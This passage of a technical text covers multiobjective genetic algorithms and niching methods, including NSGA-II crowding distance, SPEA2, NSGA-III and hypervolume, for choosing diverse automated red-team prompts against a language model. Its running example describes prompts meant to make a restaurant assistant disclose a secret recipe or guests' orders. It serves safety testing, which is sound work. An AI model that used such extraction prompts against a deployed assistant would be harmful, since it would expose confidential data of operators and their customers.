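Carlos Fonseca and Peter Fleming's MOGA (1993), a multiobjective genetic algorithm, gives each candidate a rank of one plus the number of candidates that dominate it. Among the four prompts that illustrated dominance earlier, A, B and C have rank 1, and D has rank 2 because only B dominates it. Among candidates of equal rank, MOGA then divides each one's fitness by a niche count, as in ordinary sharing, with distance measured in objective space. Using objective space makes the niche radius easier to choose, because a developer usually knows the range of the scores in advance. Fonseca and Fleming derived the radius σ from that range and the population size N. For two objectives that both run from 0 to 1, their equation gives σ = 2/(N − 1), or about 0.02 for 100 candidates.

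The niched Pareto genetic algorithm of Jeffrey Horn, Nicholas Nafpliotis and David Goldberg (1994) runs tournaments between two candidates, using a random comparison set. If members of the set dominate only one of the candidates, the other wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the smaller niche count wins. The program normally counts neighbours in objective space for this algorithm also. Because they were combining sharing with tournaments, Horn and his co-authors adopted the correction of Oei and colleagues.

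N. Srinivas and Kalyanmoy Deb's non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm, or NSGA, also dates from 1994. It splits the population into layers. The non-dominated candidates form the first front, those that become non-dominated once the first front is removed form the second, and so on. All members of the first front start with the same fitness, which they then share with their neighbours. Members of the second front start with a fitness just below the lowest shared fitness in the first.

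NSGA measures distance between the candidates themselves, not between their scores as MOGA does. In a prompt search, NSGA therefore reduces the fitness of two paraphrases even if their scores are very different, but not that of two unrelated prompts with equal scores. MOGA reduces the fitness of the unrelated prompts instead.

### NSGA-II and the crowding distance

Deb and three colleagues replaced NSGA in 2002 with NSGA-II, which needs no niche radius but measures distance in objective space. Doerr, Ivan and Krejca (2024), in *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule*, count more than 50,000 citations of it and describe it as by far the dominant multiobjective algorithm in practice. With a population of N, one generation runs as follows:

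1. Create N offspring and add them to the N parents.
2. Sort all 2N candidates into fronts, as NSGA does.
3. Accept whole fronts, starting with the first, for as long as they fit into N places.
4. In the front that no longer fits, compute each candidate's crowding distance, accept those with the largest values, and break ties at random.

The crowding distance estimates how isolated a candidate's scores are. The program sorts the front by each objective in turn and looks at the two neighbours on either side of the candidate. For candidate i and m objectives,

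$$\mathrm{CD}(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{f_j(\text{next}) - f_j(\text{previous})}{f_j^{\max} - f_j^{\min}}$$

"Next" and "previous" are the neighbours of i when candidates are sorted by objective j, and the denominator is the range of that objective on the front. A candidate that comes first or last on any objective has an infinite crowding distance, so the search keeps the ends of the front if it can.

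Suppose six prompts have the scores (x, 1 − x) with x = 0, 0.30, 0.32, 0.60, 0.85 and 1, and two of them must be removed. Both objectives have a range of 1, and the second ranks the prompts in the reverse order of the first, so a prompt's crowding distance is twice the gap in x between its neighbours.

| x | Crowding distance at the start | After removing 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite |
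| 0.30 | 0.64 | 1.20 |
| 0.32 | 0.60 | removed |
| 0.60 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

NSGA-II ranks the prompts once, using the first column of distances, and removes 0.32 and 0.30. Each had a low distance only because the other was close to it. Removing both leaves no prompt between 0 and 0.60. If the program recomputes the distances after the first removal, the distance for 0.30 nearly doubles, so the program removes 0.85 instead. The remaining prompts are 0, 0.30, 0.60 and 1, and the largest gap is 0.40, the smallest possible for four of these prompts if both ends stay. Saku Kukkonen and Deb proposed this recomputation in 2006.

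### SPEA2, NSGA-III and hypervolume

Other algorithms also sort by dominance but measure isolation differently. SPEA2, which Eckart Zitzler, Marco Laumanns and Lothar Thiele published in 2001, keeps an archive of fixed size. It adds a density term, 1/(d_k + 2), to a penalty for being dominated. Here d_k is the distance in objective space to the k-th nearest candidate, and k is usually the square root of the number of candidates. When the archive has too many non-dominated candidates, SPEA2 repeatedly removes the one whose nearest neighbour is closest, breaking ties by the second-nearest neighbour, then the third, and so on. *Proven Approximation Guarantees in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) contrasts this use of all distances with the crowding distance, which depends on only two neighbours per objective.

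In the six-prompt example, 0.30 and 0.32 are equally far from their nearest neighbours, but 0.32 has a closer second-nearest neighbour, so SPEA2 removes it first. It then removes 0.85, leaving the same four prompts as the recomputed crowding distance. SPEA2 treats differences of the same size as equivalent on every objective. If one objective is severity from 0 to 1 and another is a token count of up to 2,000, token count alone will determine which prompts count as neighbours, unless the developer rescales the scores.

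Deb and Himanshu Jain's NSGA-III (2014) starts with reference directions, lines that fan out evenly across objective space. It rescales the objectives, assigns each candidate to its closest line, and fills places from the lines with the fewest candidates. If four lines meet the example's front at x = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, 0.30 and 0.32 share the second line, and 0.85 shares the last line with 1. NSGA-III keeps 0, 0.32, 0.60 and 1.

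This works best when the front extends evenly across all the lines. If the front has holes or covers only a corner of objective space, many lines end up with no candidates and the rest with several each. The number of lines also grows quickly with the number of objectives. With the usual grid, dividing each objective into twelve steps gives 91 lines for three objectives and 50,388 for eight, so users with many objectives have to use coarser grids.

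Hypervolume is the size of the region of objective space that a set of candidates dominates, measured from a reference point worse than all of them. SMS-EMOA, which Nicola Beume, Boris Naujoks and Michael Emmerich published in 2007, removes the candidate that contributes least to the hypervolume. In the example, removing an inner prompt reduces the hypervolume by the gap on its left multiplied by the gap on its right. This loss is 0.0056 for the prompt at 0.32, 0.0060 for the one at 0.30 and 0.0375 for the one at 0.85. SMS-EMOA therefore removes the prompt at 0.32 first. The loss for the prompt at 0.30 then rises to 0.09, so the prompt at 0.85 is removed next.

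The reference point determines how much the ends of the front contribute to the hypervolume. With a reference point of (−1, −1), removing the prompts at x = 0 and x = 1 would reduce the hypervolume by 0.30 and 0.15 respectively, so both stay. With (0, 0), they add no area, so the program would discard both and keep the near-identical pair. Hypervolume also depends on spacing. *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) collects proofs that even spacing maximises hypervolume on a straight front. On a curved front, the optimal spacing depends on the slope, so some stretches get more candidates than others.

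### How evenly NSGA-II covers a front

Zheng and Doerr measured gaps on a function called OneMinMax. Like TwoMax, it uses the number of zeros and the number of ones in a string of n bits, but it treats them as separate objectives. Gaining a one means losing a zero, so every string is Pareto-optimal, and the front has n + 1 points. With N candidates, including both ends of the front, the largest gap is at least n/(N − 1), rounded up.

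Each version of the algorithm was run 20 times on 601-bit strings, and the largest gap was recorded once the search had found both ends of the front.

| Population | Smallest possible gap | Ranking once, median | Recomputing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | 3 | 8 | always 3 |
| 151 | 5 | 15 | 5 in most generations, otherwise 6 |
| 76 | 9 | 26 | median 11 |

The medians for ranking once come from whichever of two measurement periods was better for that method.

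One cause of gaps appears when parents and offspring together cover each point of the front exactly once. All inner candidates then have the same crowding distance, so NSGA-II removes a random half of them. Zheng and Doerr prove that this almost always leaves a gap whose length grows with the logarithm of n, whereas removing every second candidate would leave no gap longer than 2. Random removal is much like tossing a coin for each of 600 points, and the longest run of heads in 600 tosses is typically eight or nine, close to the gap in the experiment. Zheng and Doerr also construct a population in which ranking the candidates only once opens a gap of a third of the front, although a different selection would leave no gap longer than 4. They do not expect such populations to be common, and they could not prove how often the ordinary algorithm encounters either situation.

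If the program recomputes crowding distances after each removal and the population contains both ends of the front, the search reaches a state in which no gap exceeds 2n/(N − 3), or 1 if that is larger, and it never leaves that state. The proof is an averaging argument. The finite crowding distances add up to at most 4, because each stretch of the front counts at most twice for each of the two objectives. At most four candidates have infinite distances, so while more than N candidates remain, at least one has a distance of 4/(N − 3) or less, and the program removes the candidate with the lowest distance. On this front, removing a candidate opens a gap of n/2 times its crowding distance, which is at most 2n/(N − 3). For 601 bits and 76 candidates, this bound allows gaps of up to 16, and the experiment had a median of 11.

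The same guarantee holds for a version that creates and removes one candidate at a time. Recomputing crowding distances also takes little computation, because with two objectives each removal changes at most four others. A developer who uses NSGA-II with two objectives therefore has little reason to rank only once.

### Three or more objectives

Recomputing does not help with three objectives. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, give an example with five candidates and four objectives:

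- A: (99, 101, 0, 200)
- B: (101, 99, 0, 200)
- C: (0, 200, 99, 101)
- D: (0, 200, 101, 99)
- E: (100, 100, 100, 100)

A and B have nearly the same scores, as do C and D, while E is far from all four. A sensible rule would drop one member of a pair, but NSGA-II drops E because it has the smallest crowding distance. E lies between A and B on the first two objectives and between C and D on the last two, and its neighbours are only 2 points apart on each. All four objectives have a range of 101, so E's crowding distance is 4 × 2/101, or about 0.08. Each of the other four gets at least 0.98 from every objective.

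The formula treats each objective separately, so a candidate can have close neighbours on every objective but no neighbour that is close overall. This cannot happen with two objectives when no candidate dominates another, because a higher score on one objective then means a lower score on the other, so sorting by either objective gives each candidate the same neighbours.

The theorem concerns versions of OneMinMax with three or more objectives. With four objectives, the function splits the string into two halves and counts the zeros and ones in each. Even if the population is a large constant multiple of the front's size, NSGA-II misses a constant fraction of the front for a time exponential in the front's size. This holds regardless of how the algorithm creates offspring or whether it recomputes distances.

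The proof bounds the number of candidates with a crowding distance above zero. When many candidates have the same score on an objective, that objective adds to the crowding distance of only the first and last of them in the sorted list. If objective j has ν_j possible values, at most 2(ν₁ + … + ν_m) candidates can have a positive distance. For four objectives and strings of 40 bits, that is 168 candidates, while the front has 441 points. A population of 1,764 grows to 3,528 with its offspring, so at least 3,360 candidates have a crowding distance of zero, and the program removes 1,764 of these at random. If only two candidates have a particular combination of scores and both have zero distance, the search has about a one in four chance of losing that combination in a single generation.

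In the experiments, populations of 1,764 and 112,896 had both not covered the front after 1,000 generations, which took about 1.8 million evaluations for the smaller population. GSEMO, a much simpler algorithm that stores one candidate for every non-dominated combination of scores, covered the front after 88,400 evaluations on average.

The count applies to any objective with few possible values, such as the short scales that judges of model responses often use. Suppose a prompt search has three objectives, each graded from 1 to 10. At most 2 × 30 = 60 candidates on a front can have a positive crowding distance, but the front can contain up to 75 different combinations of grades. With all 75 present, the selection of at least 15 would depend on chance whenever there were too few places for the whole front. A finer scale would raise the limit but would not correct the misjudgement of isolated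 candidates like E.

### Repairs proved since 2022

Two of the alternatives, NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA, avoid the failure. *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* (Wietheger and Doerr, 2022) proved that NSGA-III covers the front of three-objective OneMinMax in an expected number of generations of order n log n, if it has somewhat more reference points than the front has points. Later proofs gave similar guarantees for SMS-EMOA. Other researchers have repaired NSGA-II itself, so its many users would not have to switch.

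Doerr and colleagues change only the last step of selection, where NSGA-II breaks ties at random. Suppose 100 candidates are tied for 20 places, 90 of them with one combination of scores and 10 with another. Random selection keeps, on average, 18 from the first group and 2 from the second. The balanced rule divides the places evenly between the combinations, so it keeps 10 of each. Fortin and Parizeau had suggested something similar in 2013. With the balanced rule and a fixed number of objectives, NSGA-II covers the front of OneMinMax in polynomial time. For strings of 40 bits and four objectives, the theorem requires a population of 609 for a front of 441 points.

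With two objectives, the balanced rule also makes the choice of population size less important. In 50 runs per setting, both versions needed about the same number of evaluations when the population was two or four times the size of the front, and the balanced version needed significantly fewer at eight and sixteen times. But the rule only breaks ties in crowding distance and doesn't change the distance itself, so NSGA-II with balanced ties would still drop E if one of the five candidates in the four-objective example had to be removed. The guarantee doesn't cover such cases because it assumes the population has room for the whole front.

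Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024), in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II*, change the distance itself. They too sort the candidates by each objective, but they compare a candidate with all those ahead of it in the list, add up the differences on every objective, and take the smallest total:

$$\mathrm{tCD}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\; \min_{y \text{ ahead of } x \text{ on } i}\; \sum_{a=1}^{m} \frac{|f_a(x)-f_a(y)|}{f_a^{\max}-f_a^{\min}}$$

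A candidate at the top of any list has an infinite value. Under this "truthful" crowding distance, E rises from 0.08 to 8, because it differs from each of the other four by 202/101 = 2, and that amount is added for each of the four objectives. Whether E is kept still depends on how ties are broken. B is best on the first objective and D on the third, but C ties with D on the second and A ties with B on the fourth. If A and C are ranked first in those ties, all four have infinite values and E is removed. In a large population, a few candidates with infinite values matter much less.

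With the truthful distance, the population needs to be only as large as the largest set of candidates that do not dominate one another, which is 441 in the 40-bit example. Computing the distance takes time proportional to the square of the number of candidates, about the same as sorting them into fronts.

*Proven Approximation Guarantees in Multi-Objective Optimization* studies populations too small to cover the Pareto front. It proves that NSGA-II can get close to the best possible spacing but then, with overwhelming probability, take more than polynomial time to reach it, a difficulty SPEA2 does not have. *SPEA2+* (2026) proposes an improved density estimate for SPEA2, with its own runtime guarantees.

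No repair makes the front smaller. On OneMinMax with n bits and m objectives, the front has (1 + 2n/m)^(m/2) points. For 40 bits, that is 41 points with two objectives, 441 with four and 14,641 with eight. The same expression is a factor in the runtime bound that *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (2026) proves for NSGA-III on a harder function, for any number of objectives. A search that has to query a model for every evaluation could not cover an eight-objective front of this size under any of these rules, so it could only sample it.

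### Distance between scores and distance between tests

All these theorems count a front as covered when the population contains one candidate for each combination of scores. Zheng and Doerr point out that finding all Pareto-optimal candidates is a different goal, which belongs to another branch of the field. In two-objective OneMinMax with 40 bits, for example, about 138 billion strings have exactly twenty ones. Some of these strings differ from each other in every position, but they all share one point on the front, and the population needs only one of them to cover it. A string with twenty ones and a copy with one more bit set cover two different points.

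The same is true of prompts. For the restaurant assistant that must keep its soup recipe and its guests' orders secret, a judge could score the severity of each disclosure and how plausible it is that a real user would send the prompt.

| Prompt | Severity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| P: a new chef asks for the soup recipe | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P′: the same request, politely reworded | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Q: a health inspector asks what table six ate | 0.8 | 0.5 |

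No prompt dominates another. If the suite has room for two, NSGA-II keeps P′. P and Q have identical scores, so the choice between them depends on the order in which the algorithm happens to sort them. SPEA2 does the same, as does hypervolume selection with a suitable reference point. If Q is dropped, both remaining prompts ask for the recipe, and the suite never tests whether the assistant reveals a guest's order.

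The repairs to NSGA-II make this worse. Zheng and colleagues prove that among all candidates with the same scores, exactly one has a positive truthful crowding distance and the others have zero. This is an advantage for their purpose because repeats do not take up places in the population. In a prompt search, however, unrelated prompts that happen to have the same scores become the first candidates for removal. GSEMO goes further and replaces a stored candidate with any new one that has equal scores.

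Equal scores are likely to be common. With two objectives graded from 1 to 10, a front has at most ten combinations of grades. If the target model has 30 failure types and the search has found one non-dominated prompt for each, at least 20 of those prompts must repeat another prompt's combination. Distance on the front can also come from noise alone. If the target model answers differently each time and both scores depend on its answer, running one prompt twice can produce two non-dominated candidates that are far apart on the front.

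*Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) uses NSGA-II, SPEA2 and two other algorithms to choose groups of text changes, such as deleting characters or substituting synonyms, that make a language model change its answer. One objective is the rate at which a change succeeds, multiplied by how similar the changed text remains to the original, and the other is the number of tokens used. A success rate of 0.33 with a similarity of 0.87 gives 0.29, and so does a success rate of 0.58 with a similarity of 0.50. If two groups with these scores use the same number of tokens, the objectives do not distinguish them, even if one is based on typing errors and the other on synonyms. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to find an effective group of tests that uses few tokens, but spread along the front would not show that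 the groups test different weaknesses.

Scores can carry information about content if the developer chooses objectives that capture it. If each objective is whether a different model fails, the distance between scores is the distance between outcome vectors, which is the right measure for estimating a failure rate. Selecting by dominance can still discard tests, however. In the earlier restaurant table, the inspector's question made models X and Z fail, so it would dominate the plain question about a guest's order, which made only X fail.

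Alternatively, each category of harm could have its own severity score, so that prompts that draw out different harms would lie far apart. But twelve categories would mean twelve objectives, and with that many the ordinary crowding distance fails and the front may be too large to cover. Prompts that cause the same harm by different means could also still have equal scores.

### Measuring distance in test space or making diversity an objective

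The direct remedy is to keep dominance but break ties by the distance between prompts, as the 1994 NSGA did. Suppose P and P′ lie 0.1 apart in test space, and Q lies 0.8 from both. P and P′ are then the most crowded, so the search drops one of them and keeps Q.

Theory offers some support for this. Doerr and colleagues cite a version of NSGA-II that recombines parents and reorders candidates to maximise the number of positions in which strings differ. With a population of N and strings of n bits, its proved runtime is of order N²4^k + Nn log n on a function whose front has isolated ends. A search without recombination can reach those ends only by changing k bits at once, and the ordinary algorithm needs time of order Nn^k. For n = 100, k = 4 and N = 400, these expressions come to about 4 × 10⁷ and 4 × 10¹⁰, leaving out constant factors. The modified version also adds recombination, so the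 thousandfold difference is not evidence for the distance measure alone.

The search considers distance in test space only after ranking prompts by dominance. Suppose a prompt R makes the assistant reveal the staff rota, a mild and unrelated failure with scores of 0.5 and 0.4. P, P′ and Q all dominate R. If the first front fills the population, the search discards R without measuring its distance from any other prompt.

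Adding diversity as a third objective keeps R on the Pareto front. Suppose each prompt's diversity score is its distance from the nearest other prompt, and R's score is 0.9. No other prompt can then dominate R. Q now dominates P, because it matches P on severity and plausibility and has a distance of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for P. P′ stays on the front because of its plausibility, so the search keeps P′, Q and R, one prompt for each secret.

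The same protection applies to useless prompts. A string of random words with zero severity may lie further from the other prompts than any real request does, in which case no prompt can dominate it. NSGA-II also gives it an infinite crowding distance because it ranks first on one objective. A search for safety tests therefore needs a minimum severity below which prompts get no credit for distance.

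If the program measures distance from earlier tests, two new copies can survive together, as with prompt C and its paraphrase. If it measures from the current population instead, each copy has a distance of almost zero because of the other. Other prompts may then dominate both, and the search loses the failure they expose. The same problem occurs in NSGA-II with 0.30 and 0.32, and the fix in both cases is to remove one of the pair and then recompute the other's distance.

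When diversity is measured within the population, a prompt's score can fall whenever a similar prompt joins. The proofs about NSGA-II assume that scores stay the same from one generation to the next, so that a point on the front, once found, remains on it. Their guarantees against losing points on the front therefore do not apply when diversity is scored this way.

If severity is the only other objective, adding diversity makes two, and the crowding distance works as intended if the program recomputes it. If the search already uses severity and plausibility, diversity is a third objective, and the developer needs NSGA-III, SMS-EMOA or a repaired NSGA-II. Using distance only to break ties avoids the extra objective and gives nonsense prompts no special protection, but it loses mild failures like R. Setting a minimum severity is easier than recovering a lost failure type, so making diversity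 an objective seems better when the purpose is to find failures.

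## Experiments on problems whose solutions are known

Researchers can test whether these rules keep different solutions by running them on artificial functions. The designers of these functions know how many peaks there are and where each one lies, so they can count the peaks that a search missed. A red team that finds twelve types of failure in a language model cannot tell how many more there are, because its only list of the model's failures is the one its search produced.

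### Encoded and decoded distance

*An investigation of niche and species formation in genetic function optimization* (Deb and Goldberg, 1989) provided early evidence on sharing and crowding. Sareni and Krähenbühl cite it as showing that De Jong's crowding makes replacement errors and that sharing worked slightly better with distance measured on decoded values instead of encoded strings.

Many genetic algorithms store a candidate as a string of bits and decode it into a number before scoring it. In ordinary four-bit binary, 7 and 8 are written 0111 and 1000, which differ in every bit, while 0 and 8 are written 0000 and 1000, which differ in only one. Sharing based on bits would therefore penalise 0 and 8 as similar, although they are about half the range apart, and treat 7 and 8 as unrelated, although they probably lie on the same peak. Gray coding, which Sareni and Krähenbühl used, gives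 consecutive numbers strings that differ in one bit. Distant numbers can still have similar strings, since 0000 and 1000 then stand for 0 and 15.

The reported advantage of decoded distance was small. In addition, the program fixes a single decoding for each bit string. A prompt's wording is its encoded form, but a developer could decode it as the harm it concerns, the method of attack or the response it elicits, and each choice gives a different distance.

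Deb and Goldberg also worked out when two peaks of unequal height can both keep members under sharing. *Supplemental information for Ecological Theory Provides Insights into Evolutionary Computation* restates their condition, which in the notation used earlier is

$$\mathrm{sh}(d_{12}) < \frac{f_2}{f_1}$$

Here f₁ and f₂ are the heights of the higher and lower peaks, and d₁₂ is the distance between them. If nearly all of N candidates are on the higher peak, each has a shared fitness of about f₁/N. A newcomer on the lower peak has a shared fitness of about f₂/(N × sh(d₁₂)), which is larger than f₁/N only if the condition holds.

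With α = 1, this means peaks of 0.9 and 0.6 must be more than a third of a niche radius apart, and peaks of 0.9 and 0.1 more than eight-ninths. The milder a failure is, the more it must differ from a severe one to survive beside it. Even when both peaks survive, overlap reduces the lower one's share of the population. At half a radius apart, peaks of 0.9 and 0.6 settle at eight and two members in a population of ten, compared with six and four when they do not overlap.

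### Millions of misleading peaks

Goldberg, Deb and Horn (1992) studied a much harder problem in *Massive Multimodality, Deception, and Genetic Algorithms*. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, by Deb, Horn and Goldberg, describes how to build such problems by joining several small functions, each with two best solutions and many misleading ones. Sareni and Krähenbühl used a version with 30 bits in five blocks of six. A block scores 1 if its bits are all zeros or all ones. The 20 arrangements with exactly three ones are misleading peaks that score about 0.64, so each block has 22 peaks and the whole function has 22⁵, or about 5.2 million. Only 32 of them reach the maximum score of 5.

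A search that always makes the best single-bit change solves a block only if the block starts with at most one bit out of place, as 14 of the 64 possible blocks do. All five blocks start that way in about one in 2,000 strings.

Sareni and Krähenbühl found that sharing on the raw scores located none of the 32 best solutions, which agreed with the result of Goldberg and colleagues. They report that Goldberg had solved the problem with sharing by raising fitness to the power of 15 and using a population of 5,000, and they cite his 1991 work with Oei and Chang for that run.

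The condition for coexistence suggests why raising scores to a power helps. Each best solution has 100 misleading peaks three bits away, each with a score of 4.641. With a niche radius of six bits and α = 1, the sharing function between a best solution and each of these peaks is 0.5. The ratio of their raw scores is 0.93, well above 0.5, so the misleading peaks coexist with the best solution. Raising the scores to the 15th power lowers the ratio to 0.33, which is below 0.5, so the best solution can displace them.

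A prompt search could not safely use this setting, because if a judge scored a response 5% too high, the 15th power would more than double that prompt's fitness. The benchmark also counts only the 32 best solutions as successes, so a search that kept 100 different misleading peaks would score zero. In a safety suite, though, a slightly milder failure is worth keeping if it has a different cause.

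### Four niching methods compared

Sareni and Krähenbühl ran sharing, clearing, deterministic crowding and restricted tournaments on this function and on two easier ones. Both easier functions have five unevenly spaced peaks between 0 and 1. The peaks all have a height of 1 in one function and fall from 1 to 0.25 in the other. They counted a peak as found if a candidate lay within a niche radius of it and reached at least 80% of its height.

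Clearing did best on the easier functions, and sharing also worked well there as long as recombination did not mix the niches too much. Standard uniform crossover, which takes each bit from either parent with equal probability, destroyed subpopulations that sharing had built. Pairing similar parents gave slightly better results than the other recombination schemes.

Deterministic crowding found all five peaks of one function within the first few generations, but its candidates gradually moved from the third peak to the fourth, and by generation 200 none was left on the third. Sareni and Krähenbühl attribute this loss to replacement errors among candidates at the edges of niches. The proof that deterministic crowding protects separate lines of descent assumes no recombination, but every pair of parents recombined in this experiment. A prompt search that asks a language model to merge two attacks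 may therefore lose failure types even if it uses deterministic crowding.

One measure in the comparison favours redundancy because it compares the population with an ideal in which the number of members at each peak is proportional to the peak's height. For 100 candidates on the function with unequal peaks, the ideal numbers are about 29, 27, 22, 14 and 7. The number of peaks kept is a more useful measure for a suite that needs one item per failure type.

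Each method evolved 100 candidates for 200 generations on the function with millions of peaks, and the results were averaged over 100 runs. Clearing kept 14 to 15 of the 32 best solutions, more than any other method. Restricted tournaments beat deterministic crowding, though the population was small for a fair test of crowding. Mahfoud had reported that deterministic crowding needs more than 20 candidates per niche, or over 640 here.

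Sareni and Krähenbühl also chose their settings using knowledge that a red team would not have. On the easier functions, the niche radius was 0.1, below the smallest gap between peaks, 0.167. On the hard function, it was six bits, which is 0.2 of the greatest possible distance and exactly the distance between neighbouring best solutions. They tuned the window for restricted tournaments by experiment on the easier functions. They call clearing the best method only if the user estimates the niche radius and capacity correctly, so the comparison is weak evidence for choosing clearing when the radius is a guess.

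### Measuring spread along a front

*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) compares NSGA-II with SPEA, the predecessor of SPEA2, and PAES, which improves one candidate at a time and compares it with an archive. The experiments used nine problems with two objectives and known fronts, and allowed up to 25,000 evaluations per run.

They measured two things. Convergence was the average distance from each solution found to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced points on the true front. Spread was

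$$\Delta = \frac{d_f + d_l + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |d_i - \bar d|}{d_f + d_l + (N-1)\bar d}$$

Here N is the number of solutions found, d_i is the gap between consecutive solutions in objective space, and d̄ is the average gap. The terms d_f and d_l are the distances from the two ends of the front to the nearest ends of the solution set. A lower Δ is better, and it is zero if the solutions are evenly spaced and reach both ends of the front.

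In the earlier six-prompt example, NSGA-II left prompts at 0, 0.60, 0.85 and 1 when it ranked them only once. Their gaps of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 give Δ = 0.53. Recomputing the crowding distance left prompts at 0, 0.30, 0.60 and 1, which gives Δ = 0.13.

NSGA-II had the best spread on all nine problems and the best convergence on seven, while PAES had the worst spread. NSGA-II's inventors ran the comparison, but they used the settings recommended for the other two algorithms and say they did not search for the best settings for their own.

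A search can spread its solutions well along the wrong front. The test problem ZDT4 has 21⁹ (about 794 billion) local fronts, only one of which is the true front. NSGA-II got stuck on one of the others but still spread its solutions well along it. It reached the true front when Deb and colleagues changed a setting so that mutation made larger changes. A prompt search could likewise find a well-spread set of moderately harmful responses and miss much worse ones.

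Δ also depends only on scores. Deb and colleagues mention that the crowding distance could measure distance between candidates instead, but they measured it in objective space in all their experiments. Neither of their measures would change if every solution came from one small region of the candidate space.

### Different solutions with equal scores

Later benchmarks test for this loss. They use problems in which several separate groups of candidates produce the same Pareto front, as happened on a small scale when the soup-recipe request P and the guest-order request Q had equal scores. A search that covers the front with candidates from only one group still fully meets the criteria of an algorithm such as NSGA-II.

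Researchers measure what a search has missed with the inverted generational distance in the space of candidates, or IGDX. They take a large sample of the known solutions, find the distance from each to the nearest candidate the search returned, and average the distances. If the known solutions lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the search returns only 0, IGDX is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. If it returns 0 and 2, IGDX falls to 1/3. *Multimodal Multi-objective Optimization* (2022) notes that IGDX does not measure diversity in objective space, so studies usually report a separate measure for the front.

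Deb and Tiwari (2008) proposed the Omni-optimizer, in *Omni-optimizer*, for problems with one or several objectives. It was one of the first algorithms designed to keep equivalent solutions, and its crowding distance accounts for both the scores and the candidates. In *A Niching Indicator-Based Multi-modal Many-objective Optimizer* (2020), it ranked second among the tested algorithms at finding equivalent solutions. Ordinary NSGA-II often covered the front best on the two-objective problems in that study, ranking first on six of them.

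In *Niching Diversity Estimation for Multi-modal Multi-objective Optimization*, Peng and Ishibuchi (2021) measured the effect of a small change that adds niches to NSGA-II and SPEA2. When either algorithm estimates how crowded a candidate's scores are, it compares them only with the scores of that candidate's nearest neighbours in the space of candidates. The number of neighbours is the square root of the number of candidates under comparison. P and Q would then no longer count against each other if each had enough closer neighbours.

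Each algorithm ran 31 times on ten problems, with 100 candidates and 50,000 evaluations per run. The table gives average results for two of the problems. SYM-PART has nine equivalent groups of solutions, and Omni-test comes from Deb and Tiwari's work. Front error measures distance from the true front in objective space. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Problem | Algorithm | IGDX, original → with niches | Front error, original → with niches |
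|---|---|---|---|
| SYM-PART | NSGA-II | 7.13 → 0.065 | 0.0081 → 0.0124 |
| SYM-PART | SPEA2 | 6.63 → 2.08 | 0.0074 → 0.0138 |
| Omni-test | NSGA-II | 1.26 → 0.36 | 0.0100 → 0.0192 |
| Omni-test | SPEA2 | 1.31 → 1.25 | 0.0081 → 0.0138 |

In a typical run on SYM-PART, ordinary NSGA-II found almost no solutions in six of the nine groups. With niches, it covered all nine. Niches significantly improved NSGA-II's IGDX on all ten problems. They also improved SPEA2's on nine, but made no significant difference to it on Omni-test. On SYM-PART, the IGDX of SPEA2 with niches had a standard deviation of 2.32, larger than its average, so some runs must have gone much better than others.

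Both algorithms covered the front less well on all ten problems when niches were added. NSGA-II's front error rose by 18% to 109%. With only 100 places, keeping candidates to preserve other groups leaves fewer places to fill gaps along the front. A developer looking for different failures should accept this loss of coverage, since a slightly uneven range of scores matters less than losing six of nine groups.

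Using a fixed number of neighbours avoids choosing a niche radius, but it still requires assuming something about group size. If a population of 100 prompts contains 40 failure types, a prompt's ten nearest neighbours will usually include several other types, so different types will again compete on their scores.

Other ways of measuring distance between candidates have their own problems. *Decomposition in Decision and Objective Space for Multi-Modal Multi-Objective Optimization* (2020) describes a "crowding illusion", in which computing crowding distance over the whole space of candidates can make a candidate look crowded when no other is near it, as happened to E in the four-objective example. This error has many opportunities to occur in an embedding with hundreds of coordinates.

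Success on artificial functions may also not carry over to practical problems. *A Performance Investigation of Multimodal Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms* (2024) tested several algorithms on location-selection problems, and the Omni-optimizer performed poorly. TriMOEA-TA&R missed solutions because its niching method had trouble with unequal distances between them, much as sharing with a single radius does.

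### Applying the results to prompt searches

The losses in these experiments occurred even with exact scores and tens of thousands of evaluations. A prompt search has neither, so its developers should expect to lose failure types too, particularly if they select only by score. The experiments are less useful for choosing between methods, because the ranking depends on settings that the experimenters could tune to the known peaks.

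Because each evaluation took little compute, the experimenters could also repeat their runs. Peng and Ishibuchi's comparison used up to 62 million evaluations across four algorithms, ten problems and 31 runs. Tava's comparison of frozen and learning target models had only one run per condition. When results vary as much between runs as SPEA2's did on SYM-PART, a single run of each method could easily rank the methods in the wrong order.

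Noisy scores, which the benchmark functions do not have, can cause further losses. If the target model happens to refuse a prompt when the search scores it again, the search may discard the only example of a failure type.

Without a list of known failures, a developer cannot calculate IGDX or count missed peaks. They can partly check for missed failures by running the search again from a different starting population. If the second run finds new failure types, the first run was incomplete. If it finds the same ones, both runs may still have missed others, especially if they used the same distance measure and the same way of rewriting prompts.

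## Studies of similarity measures for test items

Researchers can measure distance on artificial functions by counting differing bits or taking the difference between two numbers. Prompts have no such obvious distance, so a developer has to choose a measure. Researchers have checked the common measures against human judgement, but mostly on everyday text and seldom on safety prompts.

### Comparing wording

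The simplest measures count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. If G(p) is the set of n-grams in prompt p, the Jaccard distance is

$$d_J(p,q) = 1 - \frac{|G(p)\cap G(q)|}{|G(p)\cup G(q)|}$$

When items are compared by single words, restaurant items 1 and 2 ("What went into the soup for table six?" and "What went out with the soup for table six?") share seven of ten distinct words, so their distance is 0.30. Items 3 and 5, the chef's request and the bedtime story about the same recipe, share only three of 26 distinct words ("the", "soup" and "and"), so their distance is 0.88.

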